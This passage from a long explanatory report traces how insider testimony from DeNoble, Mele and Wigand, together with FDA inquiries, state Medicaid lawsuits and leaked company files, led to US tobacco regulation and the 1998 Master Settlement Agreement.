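Subcommittee members then pressed the executives for their companies' evidence. The executives reluctantly agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). When Johnston resisted giving up trade secrets, members threatened him with a subpoena. The executives also acknowledged that manufacturers could change the amount of nicotine in a cigarette by blending different tobaccos, though they said they did it for taste.

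At the same hearing, Campbell agreed to release DeNoble and Mele from their secrecy agreements so they could testify. Eight years earlier, his company had threatened DeNoble for describing his research to other scientists. But Campbell had just told Congress that Philip Morris had hidden nothing, and refusing in front of the same audience would have been awkward.

Campbell called the session "theater bordering on circus." He was partly right, since members made speeches and interrupted the witnesses, but the publicity also made it harder for him to refuse to release the two scientists. It probably freed them to speak sooner than a court fight over their contracts would have. But because the release depended on Campbell's consent, it did not settle whether other employees could ignore such agreements when Congress wanted to hear from them.

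### What DeNoble and Mele added

Waxman's subcommittee called its next hearing, on 28 April, to rebut the executives, according to the archive note for the Carl Albert Center's *Tobacco, Subcommittee on Health and the Environment Oversight Hearing on Tobacco Products* (1994). By then anyone could read the lever-pressing study, so DeNoble and Mele were more useful for explaining what it left out, namely why Philip Morris had paid for the research and what the company had done to keep it secret.

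DeNoble testified that the ultimate goal was to replace nicotine with a substance that would not harm the heart, the Roanoke Times (1994) reported. The company had found chemicals that might have worked but never used them, and he didn't know why. The two men said that staff had brought the animals in at night or early in the morning so other employees wouldn't see them. After the two men left the company, its representatives warned them not to discuss their work and photographed one of them speaking at a conference.

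The subcommittee also had a confidential 1980 memo by Charles, DeNoble's manager. He listed nicotine's effects on the nervous system, memory, pain and arousal, and justified the research as a defense against critics of nicotine. The memo suggests that Philip Morris may have started the program partly to answer complaints about heart disease. Even so, the company's scientists were clearly treating nicotine as a substance that acted on the body, which was hard to reconcile with the executives' statements about taste.

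Steve Parrish, a senior vice president of Philip Morris USA, replied that the company had simply wanted to learn more about its own products. He said every industrial laboratory kept secrets for competitive reasons. He would not discuss the program's goals or results until he had reviewed the documents the company was preparing for the subcommittee.

DeNoble thought Philip Morris had blocked the lever-pressing paper because it disliked the findings, and the explanation he heard when the laboratory closed supports him. Parrish's point was reasonable for ordinary trade secrets, and DeNoble accepted that companies held back research to protect patents, but he said this paper contained nothing about a product.

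Leo Abood, a University of Rochester scientist who had advised the company on the program, also disputed part of DeNoble's account. He said that replacing nicotine would have made no sense because the FDA would have regulated the substitute. DeNoble speculated that Philip Morris might have avoided this by growing tobacco that naturally contained the substitute. Wyden went further than either witness and took the search for a substitute as more proof that companies controlled nicotine levels. The two Philip Morris researchers had shown that the company understood nicotine's effects on the brain, but they said much less about how its factory made cigarettes.

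### The FDA's case

The difference between knowing about nicotine and controlling it mattered because Congress's definition of a drug covered products, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body." Kessler explained that the FDA had to show both that nicotine affected the brain and that the companies intended that effect.

Campbell and the other executives had said that nicotine was in cigarettes because it occurred naturally in tobacco and contributed to taste. DeNoble could contradict this because he had worked in the company's research program. He had read its reports going back to about 1970, and later testified that he could not remember any document on nicotine research that mentioned taste. He said that all the company's work on nicotine started from the premise that people smoked mainly for its effects on the brain.

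DeNoble's evidence also helped explain patents for nicotine-like molecules that FDA staff had found early in their investigation. In two of the patents, a company described tranquilizing effects. Kessler said it took several months to understand the patents' significance. DeNoble had tested such molecules for Philip Morris and knew that the company wanted them to keep nicotine's effect on the brain. After the hearing, he gave the FDA a sworn statement and continued to work with Kessler.

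The FDA's evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels came mostly from elsewhere. Alexander Spears, a senior executive at the cigarette maker Lorillard, had told Congress that nicotine levels followed tar levels, so companies could not be manipulating them. Kessler's staff got the underlying figures from the Federal Trade Commission. Average nicotine levels, weighted by sales, had risen since 1982 while tar levels had fallen.

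The FDA's laboratory in St. Louis then tested cigarettes. The amount of nicotine varied so little from one cigarette to the next that it met the standard for a drug in tablets. In Philip Morris's Merit brand, the tobacco was 1.46 percent nicotine in regular cigarettes, 1.67 percent in the light version and 1.99 percent in the lightest. Company officials had told the FDA during a visit to Richmond that the ratio of tar to nicotine was fixed at 15 to 1. That evening, agency staff calculated that it was closer to 10 to 1 in one light brand, and the officials changed their account the next day.

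Campbell had offered an innocent explanation for part of this pattern. Filters remove tar more efficiently than nicotine, so smoke from a light cigarette contains relatively more nicotine. Filtering can explain the difference in smoke, but not a higher concentration of nicotine in the tobacco itself. The FDA concluded that manufacturers were choosing leaves with more nicotine for their lighter brands.

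The FDA proposed its rule on 11 August 1995 and issued the final version in August 1996, 28 months after DeNoble and Mele testified. The rule made it a federal violation to sell cigarettes or smokeless tobacco to anyone under 18. It banned free samples, kept vending machines out of places that admitted minors and generally limited advertising to black text on a white background, according to a summary by FindLaw, a legal information site.

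DeNoble's evidence bore more on the FDA's right to issue a rule than on the rule's contents. The restrictions were about children, and his lever-pressing experiments with rats could not explain why teenagers started smoking. The restrictions grew out of a second stage of the investigation, which looked at marketing and in which Kessler drew on his training as a pediatrician.

### Waxman loses the gavel

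Republicans won control of the House in November 1994, and Waxman lost his chairmanship when the new Congress met in January. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who had defended the tobacco industry at the April 1994 hearing, became chairman of the parent committee. Waxman (1995) told the House in *Tobacco and America's Youth* that Congress had apparently stopped investigating tobacco by July 1995. He could no longer call witnesses from Philip Morris, and the company had refused, with minor exceptions, to provide the documents on nicotine manipulation that he had requested in June 1994.

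Waxman could still speak on the House floor, so he read from internal Philip Morris documents there and put them in the *Congressional Record*. The documents showed that company researchers had spent the 1970s looking for the best ratio of nicotine to tar in low-tar cigarettes. The natural ratio was about 0.07. In 1974 the researchers reported that a low-tar cigarette with a higher ratio could match a Marlboro in strength and acceptability.

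Waxman then compared this research with the Federal Trade Commission's figures for one type of Benson & Hedges cigarette, a Philip Morris brand. Its nicotine rose from 0.06 milligrams in 1978 to 0.10 milligrams in 1983, although its tar level was the same in both years. In a statistical analysis that Waxman requested, Lynn Kozlowski, an expert on low-tar cigarettes at Penn State, put the odds that the change in the nicotine-to-tar ratio was random at less than 1 in 100,000. The analysis doesn't show who decided to raise the nicotine or why, but the earlier research makes a deliberate choice the most likely explanation. The comparison supplied the link to actual products that DeNoble had been unable to provide.

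Waxman's speeches gave the public and the FDA more evidence, but he could no longer make a Philip Morris executive answer questions about it, as he had 15 months earlier. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had said that Kessler must be "out of his mind" to consider regulating tobacco, according to the Congressional Record.

### The perjury inquiry

Prosecutors also investigated the executives' testimony. In July 1995 the Justice Department confirmed that a grand jury in Washington would consider perjury charges. A second, in Manhattan, would investigate whether companies had lied to federal regulators. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported that the perjury investigation was still open in March 1997. The investigation ended in 1999 without charges against any of the seven executives over their testimony to Congress.

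Wyden had made a conviction difficult by asking the executives what they believed, and most answered with the words "I believe." Prosecutors in a perjury case would have had to prove that a particular executive thought nicotine was addictive on 14 April 1994. They could use company research to show what his scientists had found, but he could say that he had not read it or had disagreed with it. He could also point to an older definition of addiction that required intoxication, as Johnston had begun to do at the hearing.

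An answer about a document or a decision would have been easier to check. Campbell had made several such statements, including his denial that Philip Morris manipulated nicotine, though even there he could have argued over what "manipulate" meant.

### Defeat in court and a new law

The tobacco companies challenged the FDA rule in federal court, and the Supreme Court rejected the agency's claim to authority in March 2000 by a 5–4 vote. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs or medical devices, the FDA would have to ban them, because it had found them unsafe. But since 1965 Congress had passed several laws on cigarette labels and advertising on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress had not meant to give the FDA this power.

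The Court's majority said it did not have to decide how to read the word "intended," because the FDA would lose even if the agency's reading was correct. So it did not rule on the question that DeNoble's testimony, the patents and the laboratory tests were meant to answer, and it did not reject that evidence of what the companies intended.

Congress took another nine years to give the FDA that power. In 2004 the Senate approved a bill giving the agency broad authority over tobacco. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that October, according to the Congressional Research Service report *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Feder, 2004). The House passed a similar bill by 326 votes to 102 in July 2008 (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*), but it did not become law either.

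Waxman became chairman of the full Energy and Commerce Committee in 2009 and sponsored the bill that finally succeeded, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on 22 June. The act put tobacco products in their own legal category, so the FDA no longer had to prove what a manufacturer intended. It also required the agency to reissue most of the 1996 rule.

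One provision dealt with the problem DeNoble had described. It required companies to give the FDA new documents about the health and behavioral effects of their products, and it let the agency ask for older research. A company can still refuse to let a scientist publish a study like the one on lever pressing, but it can't lawfully keep such research from its regulator. This requirement has lasted longer than the release Campbell granted in 1994, and it doesn't depend on a scientist coming forward.

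### DeNoble returns as a witness

The Justice Department took another route in September 1999, suing the major cigarette companies under the federal racketeering law and accusing them of conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Because the case was civil, the government didn't have to meet the criminal standard of proof and could rely on what a company had known and done over many years, rather than on what one man believed on a particular day.

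In 1994, Congress had needed Campbell's permission to hear DeNoble. Ten years later, DeNoble testified under subpoena and without payment. He appeared as a fact witness, describing what he had seen and done rather than giving an expert opinion on nicotine. He had already given evidence in four other lawsuits about smoking, though only one of those appearances was at a trial.

The government's lawyers could also check his memory against company records, which the subcommittee had only begun to obtain in April 1994. They took him through his laboratory's 1983 annual report, the memo about his promotion and both of Taussig's letters. The records mostly supported him. For example, he remembered a colleague using the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde in different brands to predict their sales with more than 80 percent accuracy, and notes from the 1982 meeting gave the figure as 96 percent.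 On other points, such as what Millhiser asked him in New York, the court had to rely on his word.

Judge Gladys Kessler, who was not related to the FDA commissioner, ruled against the main cigarette companies in August 2006. She found that they had violated the racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their control over nicotine levels, among other things. She also found that they had concealed and suppressed research. The evidence for this included DeNoble's withdrawn paper and the closing of his laboratory.

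She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She could not make them give up their past profits, because an appeals court had ruled out that remedy in 2005. The companies appealed and then fought over the wording of the corrections for years. The corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, and the companies had to state in them that they had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction.

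## How did the state lawsuits turn insider evidence into the 1998 tobacco settlement?

When the tobacco chief executives testified to Henry Waxman's subcommittee in April 1994, smokers had been suing their companies for forty years without collecting any damages. Less than six weeks later, Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating smokers. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. No state had won a verdict, but insiders and company files had supplied enough evidence to make a settlement look safer than a series of trials.

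### Why smokers kept losing

In the earliest lawsuits, the companies denied that smoking caused cancer. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who represented Minnesota against the industry, describe a 1960 trial that R.J. Reynolds won. The judge thought the jurors had never got past the question of whether cigarettes had caused the smoker's disease. Yet in 1953 a Reynolds scientist had reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The three lawyers are sure such documents would have changed the verdict. That is hard to know, since the scientist was reviewing published studies, but jurors might have given his conclusion more weight because he worked for the company.

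By the 1980s the companies had a better argument. They said smokers had chosen a known risk, because cigarette packs had carried health warnings since 1966. Jurors mostly agreed. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, 80 percent responsible for her own illness. It awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1993 the family's law firm asked to withdraw from tobacco cases because of the cost.

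The companies had made these cases expensive on purpose. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won by making its opponents spend all of their money, not by spending all of its own.

In 1994, a Philip Morris lawyer warned the company's board that addiction was the weak point in the argument that smokers chose to smoke. In 1980, an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had already passed on a warning from the industry's main law firm that addiction was the strongest weapon a smoker's lawyer could have.

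### A plaintiff that had never smoked

Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, and three friends from law school looked for a plaintiff who had not chosen to smoke, and picked the state itself. Mississippi had to cover medical care for people who couldn't afford it, and it spent about $100 million a year on illnesses caused by tobacco. In the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms’ Top Threat* (1996), Moore said the state "didn't smoke cigarettes" but had to pay for people who did.

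He filed the suit on 23 May 1994. According to Moore and Mikhail's *State Recoupment Actions*, Mississippi argued that it had paid a cost that belonged to the cigarette companies, so they had gained unfairly at its expense and owed it the money. The state also compared smoking-related disease to pollution, for which governments had already recovered clean-up costs, and asked for an injunction against marketing cigarettes to children.

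Moore and his colleagues chose Mississippi's chancery court, where a judge decides cases without a jury. This kept the case away from jurors, who had repeatedly sided with the companies. In February 1995 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

The state planned to prove its losses with statistics about smokers as a group. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a state's Medicaid program, which pays for poor people's medical care, covers 100,000 adults, and 40,000 of them smoke or used to. Treating a smoker costs an average of $3,000 a year, and treating anyone else costs $2,400. Economists find that $100 of the $600 difference comes from other habits, such as drinking, and attribute the other $500 to smoking:

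- 40,000 smokers × $500 = $20 million, or about 7.6 percent of the program's $264 million budget.
- If the federal government pays half the bill, the state's own loss is $10 million for that year.

No one has to decide whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. The invented 7.6 percent is close to a real estimate, which attributed 7.1 percent of US medical spending in 1987 to smoking.

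The companies wanted to question patients one by one, which would have turned the case back into thousands of individual smokers' suits. Judges in Mississippi and Minnesota let them question only 20. The companies also wanted the states' claims reduced by the cigarette taxes states collected and the money they saved when smokers died early. In the example, $7 million in taxes and $4 million in nursing home savings would reduce the claim to zero.

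Moore and Mikhail called the early-death argument "ghoulish." It was, but it raised a real question about whether the state could recover the amount of particular bills or only its net loss. They answered that Mississippi wanted reimbursement for bills it had paid, and that smokers had paid the taxes.

Moore also needed money and independence. Private lawyers paid the costs in return for a share of any winnings, typically 25 percent in the states that had formal agreements. Richard Scruggs, one of the friends who had developed the theory, estimated that he had spent more than $2 million by August 1996. This funding made it hard for the companies to exhaust their opponents. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, tried to stop the suit, but voters had elected Moore separately. The state's supreme court refused to block the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows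 Suit Against Tobacco Firms*.

### Wigand testifies against a court order

Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US cigarette maker, from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. It then sued him for discussing his severance pay and cut off health benefits that one of his daughters depended on. To get them back, he signed a stricter, lifelong secrecy agreement. His account comes from a CBS *60 Minutes* transcript that Senator Frank Lautenberg put into the Congressional Record in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (1996).

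Wigand gave CBS an interview in August 1995, but its managers canceled the broadcast because they feared a lawsuit for interfering with his secrecy agreement. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand in November and got a Kentucky judge to forbid him to disclose company information. But Moore had subpoenaed him for a deposition in Pascagoula, Mississippi. A judge there ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in Mississippi, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). Wigand testified on 29 November, the same day that a Kentucky appeals court upheld the order against him.

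The subpoena gave Wigand a legal reason to talk, but he still had to go home to Kentucky, where Brown & Williamson asked a judge to hold him in contempt. In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered his appeal (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify*, 1995). Philip Morris had released DeNoble from his agreement before he spoke to Congress, but Brown & Williamson never released Wigand, who therefore took a larger risk. In their 1997 negotiations with the industry, the attorneys general made the company agree to drop its suit against him.

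The Mississippi judge sealed the deposition, but somebody leaked it to the Wall Street Journal, which published it in January 1996. CBS broadcast its interview nine days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* summarized Wigand's main charges. He said Thomas Sandefur, one of the seven executives who had testified to Waxman, had often described the company's business as delivering nicotine. He accused a company lawyer of cutting 12 pages about safer cigarettes from the minutes of a research meeting. On CBS, he added that the company used ammonia to help smokers absorb nicotine faster.

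The states already had about 4,000 pages that Merrell Williams, a paralegal at one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, had taken from its files. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had called nicotine "an addictive drug." An executive in 1994 could say he had never read a 31-year-old memo, but Wigand could report what Sandefur had said and what the company was doing in the early 1990s.

Brown & Williamson gave reporters a 500-page file that portrayed Wigand as a habitual liar. The Wall Street Journal checked it and found that the evidence for many of the serious charges was thin or contradictory, and that some charges were false. There were better reasons to be cautious about his testimony. When the deposition leaked, the company's lawyers had not yet cross-examined him, and the lawyer he accused of cutting the minutes denied it under oath. CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 for earlier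 consulting work and agreed to cover his losses if Brown & Williamson won. His lawyer, Scruggs, would earn nothing from the Mississippi case unless the state recovered money.

Wigand also made at least one scientific mistake. He linked coumarin, a flavoring in the company's pipe tobacco, to rat poison and later called that statement incorrect, according to *Insider Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*, a hostile account in the West Virginia Record. None of this disproves his central claims about nicotine. But the companies could have questioned him about it at length at trial, so the states had good reason to look for evidence that didn't depend on his word.

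### Liggett breaks ranks

Some of that evidence came from another cigarette maker, Liggett, which had less than 2 percent of the market. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, feared that losing to even one state would bankrupt it. In March 1996 he settled with Florida, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi and West Virginia, according to a filing by his holding company, now called Vector Group. He also hoped the settlement would help his attempt to take over the company that owned R.J. Reynolds.

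A year later Liggett made a broader deal with 22 states. It admitted that smoking caused cancer, that nicotine was addictive and that the industry marketed cigarettes to teenagers. It also promised the states 25 percent of its pretax profits for 25 years. But Liggett had lost $14.6 million before tax in 1996, according to FRONTLINE's *1996*, so the states would have received nothing based on that year's results.

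The states mainly wanted evidence. Liggett agreed to let current and former employees testify, which spared them the fight over secrecy that Wigand had faced. It also gave up its right to keep its lawyers' papers confidential, which a former employee could not have done because the right belonged to the company.

LeBow's admissions were less impressive as testimony because he had an obvious financial reason to change his answer. In 1993 he had sworn that he did not believe tobacco was addictive, and his rivals promptly released the transcript, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

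Liggett's papers were harder to dismiss, especially those about joint meetings between its lawyers and the other companies' lawyers. The other four large manufacturers got a North Carolina judge to stop Liggett from giving these papers to the states. Liggett had agreed to give disputed papers instead to the judge in each state's case, who would decide whether to release them.

In Minnesota, Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ruled first on Liggett's confidential papers. One document dealt with the Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry funded and presented as independent. A proposed study became one of the council's special projects if the scientific director liked it and a "lawyers' special project" if he didn't. The companies claimed that the results of the lawyers' projects were legally confidential.

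### Minnesota gets the files

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota had sued in August 1994. Many observers thought the Williams papers and earlier lawsuits had already produced the important documents, but Minnesota's lawyers disagreed and used discovery to demand the rest. Brown & Williamson, which had handed over only 1,350 pages in all its previous cases, produced more than four million in Minnesota. The industry as a whole produced about 35 million.

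Nobody could have read that many pages in time without a guide. Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for 12 hours every weekday, would need nine years to read just nine million pages. But the companies' lawyers had compiled indexes of their files. R.J. Reynolds said its own indexing had cost $90 million. Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over basic facts from the indexes, such as dates, authors and titles, but not their lawyers' opinions. Getting this information took 16 months, eight of his orders and three rounds of appeals.

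Even then, the companies held back many papers as private communications with their lawyers. Minnesota argued that scientific research doesn't become legal advice just because a scientist sends it to a lawyer, and that a client who uses a lawyer to carry out a fraud loses the right to confidentiality. Fitzpatrick accepted both arguments. In April 1998, with the trial under way, the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release. Minnesota received about 40,000 of these documents, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999).

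The files included a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, the Philip Morris research director who had told DeNoble to withdraw his paper. In it, Osdene gave instructions to ship documents to Cologne, where the company ran a laboratory, and to send important letters to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about the note under oath, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. DeNoble could describe one emptied laboratory, but the note suggested that Philip Morris had a system for keeping research away from American courts.

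The files also connected separate companies. In 1973, researchers at R.J. Reynolds took apart Philip Morris's Marlboro to find out why it sold so well. They concluded that its smoke was less acidic and therefore carried more nicotine in a form that smokers absorb easily. Reynolds then tried to copy the effect. Wigand had described similar chemistry at Brown & Williamson, but he could not speak for the other two companies.

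During the trial, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that he did not know whether smoking caused disease or whether anyone had died of it. Minnesota's lawyers could counter this with a 1958 report by three British scientists who had visited the American cigarette companies. All but one of the people the scientists met believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

Much of what the companies handed over was useless. Walburn remembered thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. Her team copied the most useful one or two percent of the documents sent to Minneapolis and shared them with nearly every other state that was suing, so a new lawsuit could start with files that Minnesota had spent years obtaining.

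### The national deal collapses

The companies began negotiating before Minnesota had won most of these fights. In April 1997, a few weeks after Liggett's second settlement, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds were discussing payments of up to $300 billion over 25 years in return for protection from lawsuits, the BMJ reported. On 20 June, Moore and other attorneys general announced a deal worth $365 billion, according to The Meridian Star's *Tobacco lawsuit settled 25 years ago* (2022).

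Besides money, the companies offered to accept regulation by the FDA and to pay penalties if youth smoking did not fall enough. In exchange, smokers would lose the right to bring class actions, in which one suit covers a large group, and to seek punitive damages for past misconduct. Attorneys general could not sign away smokers' rights, so the deal needed an act of Congress. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, refused to join and prepared for trial.

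Senators made the deal tougher for the companies. John McCain's bill raised the cost to more than $500 billion, and the Senate later removed the bill's limits on damages. More industry documents came out during the debate. In January 1998, for example, Waxman released papers from a California lawsuit showing that R.J. Reynolds had surveyed more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17 in 1976, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998). Such evidence made it awkward for senators to vote to protect the companies.

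The companies withdrew their support in April and advertised against the bill as a tax increase. On 17 June 1998 its supporters fell three votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* attributes the bill's failure to growing demands for money. Those demands were probably the main reason the companies withdrew, but the bill had also lost the support of some public-health advocates, who objected to any protection from lawsuits.

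Meanwhile, the companies settled with individual states as their trials approached. Mississippi settled in July 1997 for about $4 billion over 25 years, according to Our Tupelo's *Landmark tobacco lawsuit settled 25 years ago*. Florida followed in August for about $11 billion and Texas in January 1998 for about $15 billion. Minnesota settled on 8 May 1998, just before its jury was due to deliberate. The state expected $6.1 billion over 25 years, and Blue Cross received another $469 million. Minnesota also won public access to the documents, which the companies had fought hard to prevent.

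### The Master Settlement Agreement

After the Senate bill failed, the companies negotiated with the other 46 states for a deal that did not need congressional approval. They signed it on 23 November 1998.

| | June 1997 proposal | November 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money over 25 years | About $365 billion | About $206 billion, plus about $40 billion for the four states that had already settled |
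| FDA | Companies accept regulation | No provision |
| Youth smoking | Penalties if it does not fall enough | No penalties |
| Smokers' lawsuits | No class actions, or punitive damages for past misconduct | Smokers keep their rights |
| Advertising | No outdoor ads, cartoons or human figures | No cartoons, and most outdoor ads banned |

The settlement payments have no end date. They rise with inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, and each company's share depends on its current sales, so in practice they resemble a sales tax. The states had sued over decades of deception, but smokers who bought cigarettes after 1998 paid most of the cost through higher prices.

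The agreement banned cigarette ads on buses and trains, cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, clothing with cigarette brand names, and most cigarette billboards. The companies could no longer pay to put cigarettes in films, and could give out free samples only where minors were not admitted. They could still advertise in magazines and shops. They also had to fund a new national foundation to campaign against youth smoking.

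The companies had to close the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third body that had sponsored research on indoor air. They also had to put their documents from the lawsuits online and keep adding to them until 2010, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. This requirement and Minnesota's settlement led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*. The companies can still withhold documents as trade secrets or legal advice, so the archive has gaps.

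Judges in each state approved the agreement and turned its main restrictions into court orders, so an attorney general can enforce them without proving the original case.

In return, the states gave up their claims for past and future health costs, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement also gave the companies some protection from cheaper competitors by encouraging states to pass laws that made companies outside it set money aside for possible lawsuits. This stopped them from undercutting those paying the settlement.

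The companies did not get the protection from smokers' lawsuits that they had sought in 1997. In one Florida class action, a jury found that the companies had conspired to mislead the public. The state's supreme court broke up the class in 2006 but let its members rely on those findings in their own suits, and thousands did, according to FAMRI's *Engle Trial Testimony*. The companies no longer won every case by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke. In March 2025 another jury awarded $40.58 million over a smoker's death, according to CVN's *Amaral v. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds*.

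### Did people smoke less?

Prices changed first, when Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day the agreement was signed. The increase was about a fifth of the retail price at the time.

Youth smoking fell sharply too. In the federal government's national survey, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month was 36.4 percent in 1997, 21.9 percent in 2003 and 6 percent in 2019. It is hard to say how much of this decline the settlement caused, because every state had settled by the end of 1998 and researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* credits the agreement with paying for prevention and limiting young people's exposure to marketing, but notes that it coincided with other new policies.

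Spending on prevention is easier to study because it varied so much between states. *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* (Tauras, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compared changes within states from 2008 to 2012, after allowing for national trends. In every version of the analysis, cigarette sales were lower when states spent more. The method can't fully rule out the effects of other anti-smoking measures that a state adopted at the same time.

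Washington State's experience fits that result. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that the state's prevention budget rose from 19 cents per person in 2000 to $2.51 in 2001 and $4.81 in 2005. Between 2001 and 2005, adult smoking fell from 22.5 to 17.6 percent in Washington and from 22.7 to 20.9 percent nationally. But Washington also raised its cigarette tax in 2002, and the state and national figures come from different surveys.

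*The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* used a computer simulation to separate the effects of higher prices and prevention spending in Minnesota from 1998 to 2017. It estimated that by 2017, extra prevention spending had reduced youth smoking by about one percentage point and adult smoking by 3.4 points, or 139,000 smokers. In the simulation, higher prices reduced smoking more than prevention spending did among young people, but less among adults. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people respond, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of real states.

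If prevention works, most states wasted an opportunity to reduce tobacco use. From 2000 to 2005, they put less than 4 percent of the settlement money into tobacco control and more than 20 percent into filling budget gaps. The agreement didn't restrict how they spent the money.

### Did the states become the industry's partners?

Critics argued that states had a reason to keep the tobacco companies profitable once cigarette sales were paying for state budgets. Some states had borrowed against future settlement payments, so a drop in sales could hurt them as well as the manufacturers.

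The clearest example came in 2003, after an Illinois judge ruled against Philip Morris in a case about "light" cigarettes. He told the company to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, and Philip Morris warned that this might prevent its next settlement payment. More than 30 attorneys general, whose states had sued the industry, then asked the court for a smaller bond.

In 1999 Mississippi created a trust fund to save its settlement money for health care, but politicians spent the money instead. The Meridian Star calculated from the original projections that the fund would have held more than $4 billion by 2022 if they had kept to the plan.

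Defenders can reply that states already depended on cigarette taxes before 1998, and that many later raised those taxes and banned smoking indoors, even though both measures reduce settlement payments. The money did not stop states from discouraging smoking, but it gave them a reason to keep the companies solvent, and the Illinois case suggests that states acted on it.

### Lawmaking by lawsuit

The companies also complained about who was making policy. R.J. Reynolds' lawyer Daniel Donahue called the suits an attempt to tax a legal product, which only a legislature should do. The complaint has some force, because the final agreement's payments work like a tax and its advertising limits work like regulation, and Congress had rejected a bill to do both five months earlier. According to the magazine Governing, some attorneys general had shared the concern because the same legal theory could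 be used against other industries.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the states' legal theory. A company sued by a smoker could argue that the smoker had chosen the risk, but it lost that defense if the smoker was on Medicaid and the state sued instead, even though the company had done the same thing. The state also didn't have to prove that cigarettes had harmed any particular patient.

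Moore and Mikhail had replies to much of this. The state had suffered its own loss, which it had not chosen, and the companies could challenge its statistics with their own experts. Judges already accepted statistical evidence of harm to large groups. On the concern about democracy, most of the attorneys general were elected, the companies signed voluntarily, and state legislatures passed the laws on competitors.

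The companies' agreement was less voluntary than it sounds, because they faced dozens of lawsuits at once and could not afford to lose many of them. But the states were also taking a risk. In 1999, federal appeals courts threw out similar claims by union health plans because their losses were too indirect. The states' claims might have failed for the same reason if the companies had kept fighting instead of settling in 1998.

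## How much of the policy change was due to the testimony?

The testimony probably caused less of the reform than its fame suggests. NASA would have replaced the shuttle's booster joint without the testimony, and most of the evidence against the cigarette companies came from their own files. The insiders mainly affected how quickly officials understood what had happened and whom they blamed.

| | Rogers Commission | Waxman hearings | State lawsuits |
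|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of Challenger and its crew | Question of whether companies sold nicotine as a drug | Medicaid bills for smokers' illnesses |
| Power to compel evidence | None over Thiokol; the President's order bound only federal agencies | House subpoenas, though threats were enough | Subpoenas and discovery |
| Insider's shield | Publicity | Release by Philip Morris | A Mississippi subpoena, against a Kentucky court order |
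| What the insider added | Thiokol's advice not to launch, and how its managers reversed it | Why Philip Morris studied nicotine, and how it kept the results quiet | What Brown & Williamson's chief executive said in private |
| Remedy | President's instruction to NASA | FDA rule, later struck down, then a statute | Settlement backed by court orders |
| Time to binding change | 4 months from McDonald's disclosure | 28 months from testimony to the rule, 15 years to the statute | 3 years from Mississippi's filing to its own settlement, 4½ to the national one |

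The time the lawsuits took is counted from filing because Mississippi sued 18 months before Wigand testified. The national settlement came three years after his deposition.

### The case for the testimony

Paul Light, a professor of public service at New York University, gives the 1994 tobacco hearings a great deal of credit. In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) compared the 100 federal investigations since 1945 that he considered most significant, using the historical record to score each one's effect on a four-point scale. He gave both Challenger and tobacco a three, "a fair amount." He also quotes Waxman's account that the hearings changed public attitudes and were followed by the state lawsuits, the FDA's attempt at regulation and local smoking bans. Light thinks the legislative history confirms this chain of effects, though he adds that other forces were at work.

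*Introducing the Search for Answers* (2013), the opening chapter of Light's Brookings book, suggests how a hearing could have such a large effect. Light borrows an idea from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that powerful groups often win by keeping a question from coming up for decision. On this view, the tobacco industry had avoided regulation for decades because Congress never had to take a position. The subject became much harder for Congress to avoid after seven executives denied under oath that nicotine was addictive and two researchers described what one company knew.

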